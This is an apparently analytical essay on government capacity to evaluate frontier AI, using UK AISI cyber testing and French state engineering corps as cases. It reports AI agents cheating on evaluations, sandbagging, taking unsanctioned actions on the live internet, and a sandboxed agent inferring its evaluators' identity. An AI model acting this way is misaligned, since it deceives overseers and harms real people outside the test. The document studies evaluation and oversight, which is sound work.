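# Whether a state-trained technical corps could build government capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems

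## What evaluating a frontier AI system demands of a government

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools its operator gives it, such as a command line or a web browser. A few companies build these systems. Governments want to know what the systems can do, partly because a model that helps a programmer find a software flaw can also help an intruder exploit it. They find out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what it will do once someone has bypassed its safeguards. Few people can run these tests well, and AI companies pay them far more than a ministry can.

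A state technical corps is one old answer to this kind of shortage. The state picks promising people, trains them, requires them to serve for a period and decides where they work. France has long staffed its engineering administration this way. Whether a corps could supply AI evaluators depends first on what evaluators do. One of the fullest public records of their work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

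In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated attack against a corporate computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a result that took a good deal of work to produce.

### One test from start to finish

An evaluator first has to decide who might do what, to whom, and with how much help from the model, because it cannot test for danger in general. AISI's early cyber tests adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved on because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI began to work from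 models of risk and to build its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses. In the range used for the April test, called The Last Ones, the threat is an attacker who already has a way into a small company's network and has the AI carry out the rest of the attack.

Specialists then design a task that simulates the threat. One such task, The Last Ones, has 4 subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The attacker has to steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to extract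 data from a protected internal database.

Building a range is slow, and AISI does not do it alone. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, the harder successor to its earlier range, contains no deliberate route to compromise. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped to review the design. Even so, a misconfigured router let the models skip the outer machines, which the designers had intended them to break into before reaching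 protected services.

The evaluator also needs access to the model, including access that ordinary customers do not get. AISI tests leading models before their public release, which it can do only if developers provide them. Developers fit their models with classifiers, filters that block help with an attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes switching these filters off as standard in the institute's cyber testing, which aims to measure the model's underlying ability. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, so this access depends on the developers' consent.

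A model on its own only produces text, and evaluators call the work of getting it to show its full ability in a test elicitation. Engineers wrap the model in a program that lets it issue a command, read the result and choose the next command. A model running in this loop is called an agent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the first trials of The Last Ones, in which the agent had Kali Linux, a collection of security tools that human testers also use. For long runs, software condensed the record of earlier work so that the model could keep going. The evaluator also limits how many tokens, fragments of text a few characters long, the model can read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview was still gaining from extra tokens at that limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have raised its score.

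Poor elicitation is hard to spot from outside. If a tester sets up the tools badly, a strong model gets the same low score as a weak one, and a minister who reads the score will think the model is safe. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting it. Eliciting a model's best performance is not always the right choice, though. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones and track trends over time, and it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do.

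An agent that can attack a simulated network may be able to attack a real one, so the evaluator has to contain the test. AISI runs agents in sandboxes, which are virtual machines isolated from its other systems. This proved insufficient in July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a different cyber challenge took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. They did not need to break out of the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open to match what a human attacker would have. Its security team noticed odd traffic through general monitoring and stopped the runs within about an hour, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It is now adding finer network controls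 and monitoring that can block an action during a run. A government therefore has to keep reassessing its containment as models improve.

Evaluators have to interpret a model's scores as well as record them. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The completions show whether a model can carry out the full attack, while the average is useful for ranking models that never finish. Evaluators group the steps into 9 milestones, so they can see where a model stalls but not why. AISI notes that the cause may be a lack of cyber skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. In April, Mythos Preview also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network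 part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Evaluators have to read the logs to discover this. They also have to catch models that reach the goal by cheating, which AISI found in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, and 6 out of 10 with a rate from about 31% to 83% (these are 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for small samples). Two equally able models would differ by at least this much over a third of the time (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of successes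 and failures). Cooling Tower provides better evidence of progress, because the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before.

More attempts would narrow those intervals by reducing the effect of chance, but all ten took place on the same network, and repeating the test there would not show how the model would do on a network with a different layout. This network was also easy to attack because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

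Finally, an evaluator has to report its findings to people who can act on them. AISI published the April result with plain advice to organisations about security updates, access controls and logging. The NCSC writes guidance for businesses. Help Net Security reported that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised businesses to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. AISI also informs ministers and officials, but it does not tell them what to decide. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced AISI's first survey of AI trends, specified that the survey was not meant to make policy recommendations.

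### The skills, and where people acquire them

The Last Ones needed machine-learning engineers to build the agent and elicit the model's ability, cyber specialists to design a network in which each step is hard for the right reason, and infrastructure engineers to keep the test contained. Containment includes protecting the evaluator from the models it tests. In one AISI exercise, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for errors. The Last Ones also needed statisticians, whose work goes beyond calculating intervals. AISI has built a tool that repeats a test while the result is uncertain and stops when further runs would add little.

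The same steps apply when the threat is a biological or chemical weapon or a dangerous experiment rather than a network attack. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The evaluator needs people who have done this laboratory work, because a generalist cannot write a hard question for such a model or tell a workable protocol from one that only sounds plausible.

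How much of this a course can teach is a matter of judgement, but the example suggests that some of it can be taught. Statistics is the clearest case, since universities teach it well and the methods change slowly. Cloud security and the basics of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) are also commonly taught. A school could train people on AISI's own tools, because AISI has published its testing framework, Inspect, and released further parts of its evaluation software in June 2026.

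Deep subject expertise takes longer to build. AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, and the top tier corresponds to ten years or more, which no two-year programme can provide. People recruited at 22 would reach that level in their early thirties if the state kept them, so having such experts depends more on retention than on teaching.

The skill that looks hardest to teach is elicitation on the newest models. An engineer has to sense whether a stalled run reflects a real limit or a fault in the agent program, and guess what a larger budget would change. People learn this by working with strong models every day. A frontier developer's staff get such models months before anyone else and know how the company trained them. A developer is probably the best place to learn the skill, though an institute with early access offers some of the same practice.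 AISI gained much of its experience by hiring senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Engineers also have to keep this knowledge current. AISI's July incident came from applying a judgement that was reasonable for older models to new ones.

### Four things that "capacity" can mean

When officials say a government lacks the capacity to evaluate AI, they may mean it lacks people, computing and secure facilities, access to the models, or authority to act on its findings. The remedies differ, and a corps directly supplies only people.

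Test runs cost less than a secure place to run the cyber ranges and the engineers who build them. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. Newer models can cost more, and a full evaluation includes many other tasks. AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

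Training staff does not give a government access to the models it needs to test. An unreleased model is held on the developer's machines, and if the law gives the state no right to test it, the developer decides who sees it, when, and with which filters off. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their parameters. AISI could therefore test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without relying on their makers' own services. In AISI's tests, however, the most capable models have consistently been closed, so a large staff without access to them would spend its time on systems several months behind the ones that matter most.

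Authority means the power to require a test, demand a repair or delay a release. AISI says its purpose is to inform governments. It lists funding, computing, early access and the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources, but no legal power over developers. Evaluators without such power can still influence developers, since a company may fix a fault that a competent tester shows it. AISI says it supports developers' safety decisions in this way, but the company decides what to do.

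These kinds of capacity affect one another. A developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model with testers it considers skilled and discreet, and a legislature may be more willing to give powers to an agency that knows how to use them. A corps might therefore help a government gain access and powers that the corps cannot supply itself. This is only a hope about how companies and legislators will behave, so planners should not count it as a benefit of the training when they set the budget.

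### What makes a body of staff a corps

In 2024, Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and colleagues made the case for having experts inside government in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*. The paper predates most of the tests above, and AISI's technical team had only just passed 30 researchers at the time. They compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods then available, and found that governments were proposing measures that nobody yet knew how to carry out. They called for more research to close the gap and for more technical expertise within governing institutions, so that those who write and apply the rules know what is feasible. The example of elicitation strengthens their argument, because a ministry with no experts cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, even if it pays someone else to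 do the testing.

That argument supports having expertise in government, but not any particular way of getting it. A state technical corps is one way, and it has four defining features. The state selects the members, usually early and by competition. It trains them or pays for training it has chosen. In return, they owe a service obligation, a duty to work for the state for a set time, often with repayment if they leave early. The state also manages their postings, moving them between jobs over a career or a fixed term instead of leaving them to apply for each vacancy.

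Ordinary hiring has none of this except selection, and that is for a single job. Applicants arrive with skills that someone else paid for and can leave after a notice period, so the state has to match market pay every year, or come close enough that interest in the work makes up the difference. On a tour of duty, a specialist leaves a career elsewhere to work in government for a fixed period, often two years, and then returns to it. This can bring in up-to-date elicitation skill, which is hard to teach in a course, but the person who learned why the last sandbox failed may leave before the agency designs the next one. Under a contract, the state buys a piece of work. AISI did something like this when it brought in SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy. Much of the skill in such contracts stays with the supplier.

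Unlike all of these, a corps gives its members valuable training at the start, and in return they accept years of lower pay. This works only if the training is good enough to attract people who could have gone straight to industry. In nuclear engineering or epidemiology, a government could own much of what a trainee needed to learn from. In frontier AI, companies own the best models and employ most of the people who know how to work them, so a corps would have to negotiate with them for part of its curriculum.

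## France: how the state selects, trains and posts its engineers

The French state has trained its own engineers since the eighteenth century. In 1716 the crown organised the people who built its roads and bridges into the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, and in 1747 it opened a school for them. The École des Mines followed in 1783. The revolutionary government founded École polytechnique in 1794 to teach mathematics and science to future state engineers, who then went on, as they still do, to a specialised school such as Ponts or Mines.

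In French law, a corps is a body of officials who share one statute, with its own grades and entry rules. Four corps, with about 5,000 engineers in total, make up the *grands corps techniques*. The Corps des Mines staffs energy, industry and safety administration, and absorbed the telecommunications engineers in 2009. The Corps des Ponts, des Eaux et des Forêts, also formed by a merger in 2009, covers transport, farming and the environment, and had more than 3,500 engineers according to the agriculture ministry. Members of the Corps de l'armement are military officers who mostly work for the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the agency that buys France's weapons. The fourth corps supplies statisticians to INSEE, the national statistics institute. France also employs many lower-ranking engineers, whom an earlier official report on the Vie publique site distinguishes from these senior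 corps.

Much of what follows comes from *Réforme de la haute fonction publique* (Berger, Guillou and Lavenir, 2022), a report by three senior figures whom the prime minister asked to examine the system. The report draws on more than a hundred interviews and on staff records. The corps supplied most of those records themselves, and the numbers generally date from 2020 or 2021.

### From the entrance examination to a senior post

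A typical entrant sits the competitive examination for École polytechnique at about 20, after two or three years of preparatory classes. The four-year engineering course took 571 students in 2024, according to Sifted's *Inside the French founders factory churning out AI startups* (2025). French students have military status and draw a salary. The public also pays for their teaching, which the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, estimated from 2016–17 data to cost at least €36,370 per student per year.

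Toward the end of the third year, the school ranks its students, and those who want to join a corps choose in order of rank. The Corps des Mines always fills its places from the top 20, while the armament and statistics corps have failed to fill all of theirs in some years. Nobody interviews the candidates, and one student told Berger and colleagues that it was crazy "to recruit someone for life without ever having met them".

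Polytechnique supplied 62 of the 131 people who joined the four corps in 2020. Another 31 came from other engineering schools and the *écoles normales supérieures*, which train researchers and teachers, and 37 were already public employees. Only one entered through the competition for people with doctorates, although the Corps des Mines had averaged about 31 applicants for each such place since 2015. The whole intake is small, and Mines took just 18 people in 2020.

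The corps then trains its recruits for two or three years. A Mines engineer from Polytechnique spends ten months working in an industrial company in France and eleven in a company abroad, each after a two-month technical course, and finishes with eight months of training in the corps's fields and how the state works. An armament engineer takes a specialist year at an engineering school or a foreign university, with more than six months in a company, then spends three months with an operational military unit and one month at sea. Some members of all four corps also take a doctorate, about a quarter overall. Doctoral students usually choose their own subjects, which do not always match what the administration needs.

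Engineers take up their first posting at about 25, and the corps decides where. Most Mines engineers go to a regional office or an independent regulator, where they supervise staff in a job with some technical content. A few go to ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, or to the foreign intelligence service, where the work is more technical. Armament engineers start as specialists in the DGA's technical centres. Both groups stay about 29 months on average.

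This is the only point in a career at which the corps assign people centrally. Afterwards engineers look for their next job themselves, and how much help they get depends heavily on the corps. At Mines, a personnel team of three, plus clerical staff, looks after about 700 serving engineers. It follows their early performance, plans successions for critical posts and keeps a directory of every member's career. The team is separate from the ministries that employ the engineers, so it has little reason to hold anyone back. The DGA manages its own armament engineers and moves them along set paths, from specialist to weapons-system designer and eventually to programme director. They have outside career assessments at ages 32, 37 and 42. Two ministries jointly manage the Ponts, Eaux et Forêts corps. Berger and colleagues found that the heads of this corps had no list of its members, and that the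 engineers' union had the fullest directory.

France therefore makes only limited use of managed posting. Outside the armament corps, the state directs its engineers' postings for two or three years and advises them after that.

A Mines engineer's second job is often head of an office in a ministry. The third may be in a different ministry or in a minister's private office. Around then some leave for industry, and those who stay often go on to run a group of offices.

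### Why able people join

Berger and colleagues held panels with Polytechnique students and young engineers and drew on a large government survey of senior officials. The attractions mentioned were public service, the prestige of the corps, interesting work, and the promise of a varied career with heavy responsibility early on. A 25-year-old in the corps can supervise a team of inspectors, while comparable authority would take much longer to reach in most large companies.

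The promise of advancement is also credible. About 17% of serving Mines engineers held posts that the mission counted as high-level, such as working in a minister's office or running a public agency, compared with 14% in the armament and statistics corps and 9% in Ponts, Eaux et Forêts. By statute, Polytechnique graduates must make up at least 67% of serving armament engineers, though officials were working to lift that rule in 2022.

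Industry offers similar prospects. *Polytechnique, une école d'État sous emprise*, by the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, lists the heads of Safran, Saint-Gobain, TotalEnergies and Veolia among the school's graduates. The list shows where the diploma can lead, but it is weaker evidence about the corps, because most Polytechnique students never join a corps.

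The French state paid young engineers roughly what its competitors offered, so starting pay is no obstacle to recruitment. Gross annual pay in the lowest grade averaged between €55,000 and €74,000, depending on the corps, while median pay for Polytechnique graduates aged 25 to 29 was €50,000 in a 2019 survey by the engineers' association IESF. A corps of AI evaluators would lack this advantage.

The pay gap between the public and private sectors opens later in an engineer's career. A survey by the Mines engineers' union found median net pay of €82,000 for members aged 31 to 40 in the public sector and €111,000 for those in the private sector. Between 41 and 50, the medians were €105,000 and €173,000. The survey probably overstates what a typical official gives up, because people who left presumably had better offers than those who stayed could have got. Even so, officials who move to industry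 can rarely afford to come back.

### The debt to the state

In French, an official's move to a private employer is called *pantouflage*. Officials who leave too soon owe a payment called the *pantoufle*, and engineers from Polytechnique can owe it twice.

In return for their pay, Polytechnique students promise ten years of public service, counted from the end of their three years at the school. Training in a corps counts towards the ten years, so a Mines engineer who trains for three years owes seven more in post. Someone who joins a corps but serves none of the ten years owes the school about €21,000, and someone who never joins one owes about €31,000. Partial service reduces the sum in proportion.

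Three of the four corps add an eight-year commitment of their own. At Mines, an engineer who leaves within three years owes the maximum repayment of €40,298, and one who leaves in the eighth year owes 20% of that. The table lists this with other figures from Berger and colleagues.

| Corps | Entrants in 2020 (from Polytechnique) | Corps's own repayment, at most | Average gross pay, lowest and highest grade | Members over 50 outside the public service |
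|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 18 (10) | €40,298 | €68,619 and €132,882 | 69% |
| Ponts, Eaux et Forêts | 53 (21) | €49,657 | €55,169 and €119,583 | 17% |
| Armement | 32 (22) | none | €55,043 and €105,820 | 68% |
| INSEE | 28 (9) | €31,860 | €73,894 and €130,700 | 30% |

These debts may delay a departure, but they are unlikely to explain why people stay. A Mines engineer who left at the first opportunity would owe the school and the corps about €61,000 together. The union's median pay figures for people in their thirties differ by €29,000 a year, so this debt equals about two years of extra pay. By the eighth year the corps's share has fallen to about €8,000, or a little over three months of extra pay. The armament corps charges nothing and still keeps most of its engineers well into mid-career.

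The school's rule also has a poor record of enforcement. Until 1970, graduates who went straight into industry had to repay. For decades after that, only those who had joined a corps owed anything. In *école polytechnique*, a written question to the defence minister, the member of parliament Cornut-Gentille noted that the Cour des comptes, the state audit court, had called in February 2012 for the wider obligation to be restored. It was restored for students admitted from 2015. A rapporteur of the Assemblée nationale had meanwhile remarked on how long officials took to notice the problem and work out an answer. In 2020 the Cour des comptes still judged the reform late and incomplete, and Cornut-Gentille put that passage to the armed forces minister in *Polytechnique*.

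Part of the difficulty is keeping track of graduates. When an engineer leaves a corps, the corps tells the school. Graduates outside the corps must send the school a record of their public service after five years and again after twenty, and if they don't, the school treats them as having failed to serve. A state that wants to copy the obligation therefore needs an office to track graduates for two decades.

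The tougher rule had little effect on recruitment. Berger and colleagues compared the class ranks of the corps's recruits before and after 2018, when the rule first affected students choosing a career, and found no clear change. In a school survey, 18% of respondents who had applied to a corps admitted wanting to avoid the repayment.

### Who leaves, and after how long

The mission asked each corps what had become of the people who entered in certain years. By about 2021, 67% of the Mines engineers who entered in 2000 had gone to the private sector, compared with 43% of the 2005 group, 48% of the 2010 group and 29% of the 2015 group. Most of those who leave do so after six to twelve years in state posts.

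The percentages describe different people at different ages, so they cannot be read as stages of one career. The groups are also small, with between 24 and 49 members, and different choices by two or three people would erase the difference between 2005 and 2010. Roughly half of the 2010 group had left within about eleven years. Seven of the 24 people in the 2015 group had left after about six years, before an eight-year commitment could have run out.

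Ponts, Eaux et Forêts engineers move to private employers much less often, and only 13% of their 2010 group had done so. The armament corps recorded no such departures from that year, but it counted only people it had struck off its rolls, a narrower test. Its engineers leave late in their careers. As officers, they can draw a military pension earlier than civil servants can draw theirs, and the ministry pays some of them to go. The 68% in the table therefore means something different from the 69% at Mines, where many had left in their thirties.

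If a corps of AI evaluators followed the Mines pattern and lost its members after six to twelve years, many would leave just as they reached the ten years' experience that AISI's hardest narrow cyber tasks call for. The state would still have had useful work from them before they left, perhaps enough to justify the training.

Keeping everyone also causes problems. In the Ponts, Eaux et Forêts corps, 56% of the serving engineers over 50 held the top grade, while decentralisation had cut the number of management jobs. Many had posts that did not match their experience, and 143 sat on the two ministries' advisory councils. Berger and colleagues think the state should plan for a steady flow of departures and even encourage it. That seems right for a career corps, which has to find a place for everyone who stays. Planning for departures would matter less in a corps whose members served a fixed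 term.

### The criticisms, and what defenders reply

The corps draw on a narrow part of French society. Students on means-tested grants made up 12% of Polytechnique's intake in 2018, compared with 29% in 2021 at ENA, the school for senior administrators. Women made up 16% of the Corps des Mines and 13% of the armament corps, but about a third of the other two corps. About 44% of Polytechnique's 2018 entrants had finished secondary school in the Paris region, which has a fifth of the population.

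Defenders answer that the selection happens earlier, in secondary schools and preparatory classes. Sagot (2023), in *Genre et haute fonction publique*, identified this as the mission's main hypothesis about the shortage of women. Some evidence fits it. Grant holders made up 13% of the Polytechnique students who joined a corps between 2018 and 2020, almost the same share as in the school, so the corps seem neither to filter out poorer students nor to seek them. But the method of entry also appears to matter. Women made up 49% of those the Corps des Mines recruited over five years through competitions with a selection panel, far above their share at Polytechnique. The armament corps recruited 17% women by similar means, so a panel alone does not fix the shortage.

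Ties to large companies draw sharper attacks. The Observatoire des multinationales counted executives of large companies in 6 of the 24 seats on Polytechnique's board and in 9 of the 12 on its foundation's board, and estimated that private money provides more than 15% of the school's resources. It also cites Éric Labaye, whom the French president named to chair the school in 2018. Labaye had left the telecommunications corps for the consultancy McKinsey as soon as he finished his training in 1985. It is much harder to establish whether such people influence state engineers' decisions, and the board seats alone do not show that they do.

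The counterargument is that closeness to industry makes officials competent. Heads of multinationals in defence, aviation and nuclear safety told the mission that the French officials they dealt with were technically excellent compared with their counterparts abroad. Their testimony is useful because they can compare several governments. But these officials also buy from and regulate their companies, and the executives might have reasons to like an administration staffed by former classmates.

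Another criticism is that engineers become generalist managers, but the corps differ widely. Nearly all armament engineers in the groups studied had spent more than 18 months in a technical job, as had 71% to 83% of Mines engineers, but only 22% of the 2010 entrants to Ponts, Eaux et Forêts had done so. CFDT-UFETAM (2021), a trade union that represents officials in this field, complained that too many first posts were still chosen for administrative convenience, with little thought for whether the job completed a young engineer's training. Some engineers may prefer management. In a survey by CGAAER and CGEDD, the advisory councils of the two ministries, Ponts, Eaux et Forêts engineers named leading a team among the main attractions of their current posts.

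Many of the mission's interviewees saw the engineer as a go-between who must understand specialists well enough to explain their findings to a minister. On this view, the state needs managers with real technical experience. That is a fair defence, provided they gained the experience before becoming managers and have kept it current. Employers told the mission that an engineer's later authority rested on early technical work, while many interviewees described continuing training as weak throughout the French civil service. In its reply printed in the Cour des comptes' *L'École polytechnique* (2020), Polytechnique's alumni association instead criticised decision-makers, arguing that they were not becoming more interested in scientific advice even though they knew little science, and that agencies and regions were using the corps less and less.

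The most damaging finding for a proposed AI corps is that the existing corps were slow to move engineers into digital technology. Only 6% of corps engineers under 35 in state service worked in that field, compared with 23% in infrastructure, where the state had handed over much of its role to local government. Among corps engineers who worked in the private sector, 19% were in digital firms. The mission warned that its data were sparse, but its interviewees largely agreed with the picture. Even the Corps des Mines, which the mission considered the best managed of the four, had cut its supply of junior digital engineers after absorbing the telecommunications corps, just as the state's need for them was growing. Succession planning fills existing posts, so it does not supply engineers for a new field.

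The shortage was not caused by a lack of talented students. Arthur Mensch and Guillaume Lample, two of the founders of the French AI company Mistral, studied at Polytechnique, and Sifted reports that they have since hired heavily from the school.

### The reforms proposed in 2022

The ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques launched the mission with this competition in mind, describing it as increasingly fierce and international. President Macron had begun a wider overhaul of the senior civil service in April 2021, and the government wanted to know how the overhaul should apply to engineers.

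Berger and colleagues made 33 recommendations, the central one being to manage engineers by field of expertise instead of by ministry. They proposed seven fields, including digital technology. A senior engineer would head each field, forecast the state's needs, oversee training and choose suitable first posts. No career manager would look after more than 250 people. Because the fields would have no legal status, the government could redraw them as technology changed, which is much harder to do with a corps.

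The mission wanted to end the choice by class rank. The heads of the fields would interview candidates and weigh their motivation along with their marks. More people with doctorates would enter, and a new competition would admit engineers with at least seven years' experience, at a grade that reflected their experience. The mission would have reserved 15% of places at Polytechnique and in the external competition for grant holders, and barred either sex from taking more than two-thirds of the places. But it would have kept the number of places reserved for Polytechnique unchanged, arguing that the school's prestige attracts applicants from elsewhere.

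Two proposals concern engineers' movement between the state and industry. Every corps, including the armament corps, would charge a repayment, and all would adopt the armament engineers' *période d'ouverture*, an early posting of two or three years in a private company. The administration initiates the posting and signs an agreement with the company, which reimburses the engineer's pay. The engineer keeps accruing seniority. This may be the most interesting part of the French system for AI evaluation, since it would let trainees learn elicitation inside a frontier developer. It also risks regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to share the outlook of those it oversees. An engineer who had spent two years at a developer would need to avoid evaluating that company's models for some time afterwards.

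The prime minister had asked the mission for an opinion on three legal structures. Keeping the four corps would require the least legislation and preserve names that students already know, but it risked leaving the old divisions in place. A single corps of state engineers would make it easier to move people between fields, but would replace famous names with an unknown one. The mission thought that folding the engineers into the new general corps of state administrators posed the greatest threat to recruitment, since young engineers do not naturally aspire to join a body of administrators. It thought all three could be made to work and did not choose between them. Its worries about names suggest that a corps's identity helps attract recruits, an advantage a new corps would lack for years.

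A speaker at an event of CAIA, the armament engineers' association, noted that needing engineers is different from needing corps of engineers. The mission concluded that the state needs both contract and career engineers. Contract engineers bring specialised, up-to-date skills, and the state can adjust their numbers as its needs change. Career engineers provide continuity, loyalty and a supply of people fit for the most senior technical posts. If this also holds for AI, a corps would be better suited to running an evaluation institute over the long term than to supplying its newest skills.

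Jean Castex, then prime minister, received the report on 18 February 2022 (Hôtel de Matignon, 2022). Engineers in training had started taking a common course with other future senior officials the previous September. When Sagot was writing, in the winter of 2022–23, the four corps were still separate and their reform was still under discussion. Another official report, on the state's digital staff, recommended strengthening the digital speciality within the existing corps and creating a new corps of digital engineers to serve all ministries (Vie publique).

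## France: state engineers as inspectors, from steam boilers to AI models

French state engineers have several times had to judge a dangerous technology that private companies had built and understood better than the state did. AI evaluators are in much the same position. The oldest well-documented case is the high-pressure steam boiler, which appeared in France in 1815.

### Boilers, 1822 to 1848

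High-pressure boilers ran at more than twice atmospheric pressure, usually five to ten times. They could do two or three times as much work as low-pressure boilers with the same coal, but they sometimes blew up. Fressoz (2014), in *L’émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, describes how the state responded. In March 1822, after press reports of explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister banned these boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling, which in practice kept them out of towns. The Paris health council, which strongly supported industry, refused to apply the ban. It pointed out that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to the safety valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city.

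The council tried licensing a boiler on the owner's promise to stay below two atmospheres. But nobody could watch the boiler all day, and the prefect of police insisted that safety had to come from the way it was built. The minister withdrew the ban and consulted the Academy of Sciences. In April 1823 a committee that included Laplace and Ampère proposed two devices that would work whatever the stoker did. One was a second safety valve he could not reach. The other was a pair of discs, made from an alloy of lead, tin and bismuth, that would melt and release the steam if the boiler grew too hot.

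The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* of 29 October 1823 made both devices compulsory and put the mining engineers in charge of inspection. Engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées inspected where no mining engineer was posted. An owner needed a permit and had to declare the working pressure in advance. Before anyone could sell the boiler, it had to withstand five times that pressure in a hydraulic press, and an engineer then stamped it. Engineers visited every boiler at least once a year and could call for the removal of any that had become dangerous. An owner who broke the rules risked having the whole works closed. These powers went much further than AISI's, which tests models with the developers' consent.

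The mining engineers needed an alloy that melted at the right moment, but they didn't know how hot steam gets at each pressure. The government asked the Academy to measure this for pressures of up to 24 atmospheres, and the Academy's physicists ran a glass tube 20 metres up the tower of a Paris school to do it. Mining and bridge engineers turned the researchers' science into a testing procedure that an engineer in any department could follow. The minister sent the procedure to prefects in the *Circulaire du 19 mai 1825 à MM. les Préfets des départemens*, in which he acknowledged the Academy's help.

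In 1828 the administration also fixed the minimum thickness of boiler plate with the formula e = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3, where e is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the highest working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed plate 10.2 mm thick. Fressoz believes this was the first time an equation had defined the legal form of a technical object. The quality of iron varied widely and the engineers would not rely on the trade's own grades, so they required the plate to withstand twice the test pressure, or ten times the working pressure. Boiler makers complained about the wasted metal, and in the 1850s an association of boiler users in Manchester recommended a safety factor of five. A large safety margin is a sensible way to deal with ignorance, but engineers can only set one if they have a quantity to multiply,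 and AI evaluators rarely do.

Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin reported that only 4 of the 20 boilers in his department had fusible discs. Judges saw so many breaches that they did not think a breach alone justified a conviction.

The inspectors also investigated explosions. There were 58 between 1827 and 1848, and the mining administration found a cause for all but four. It attributed about a third to workers' mistakes, while English insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for only one in ten. Fressoz argues that this was because an explosion embarrassed the engineer responsible for keeping the department's boilers in good order, which gave him a reason to report that the stoker had been drunk or asleep. The two figures come from different countries and decades, so the gap could have other causes. But the central commission sometimes rejected an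 engineer's case against a worker, which suggests that colleagues in Paris saw the problem too. An AI institute that investigated accidents involving models it had tested would face the same temptation to blame others, even if it had no ties to the developers.

A dispute over gas lighting in the same years shows a different weakness. A state that learns about a technology mainly from its leading builder is likely to write rules that suit that builder. An entrepreneur called Pauwels had built a gas holder in Paris ten times the size of the largest in London. The government asked the Academy for safety rules, and the academicians took most of them from English engineers and from Pauwels's own plant. They set no limit on size. Officials then removed the precautions that would have needed constant supervision, because the administration could not check them. The resulting rules of 1824 allowed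 enormous gas holders in every French town. By 1835 Pauwels had departed from the rules in places, and the industry argued that its newer methods were better than those the rules required.

### Refineries and chemical works

The mining engineers came late to inspecting hazardous factories. An 1810 decree required owners of dangerous or foul-smelling works to obtain a permit. For most of the nineteenth century, councils dominated by doctors examined the applications. Lyon's fifteen-member council had six doctors, four pharmacists or chemists and two vets. After a 1917 law, labour inspectors took over almost everywhere except Paris. They were mainly concerned with the workers, sometimes to the detriment of neighbours. In 1936 they advised a bleach factory in Villeurbanne to open its windows and roof vents if chlorine escaped, although its nearest neighbour was a garden for small children.

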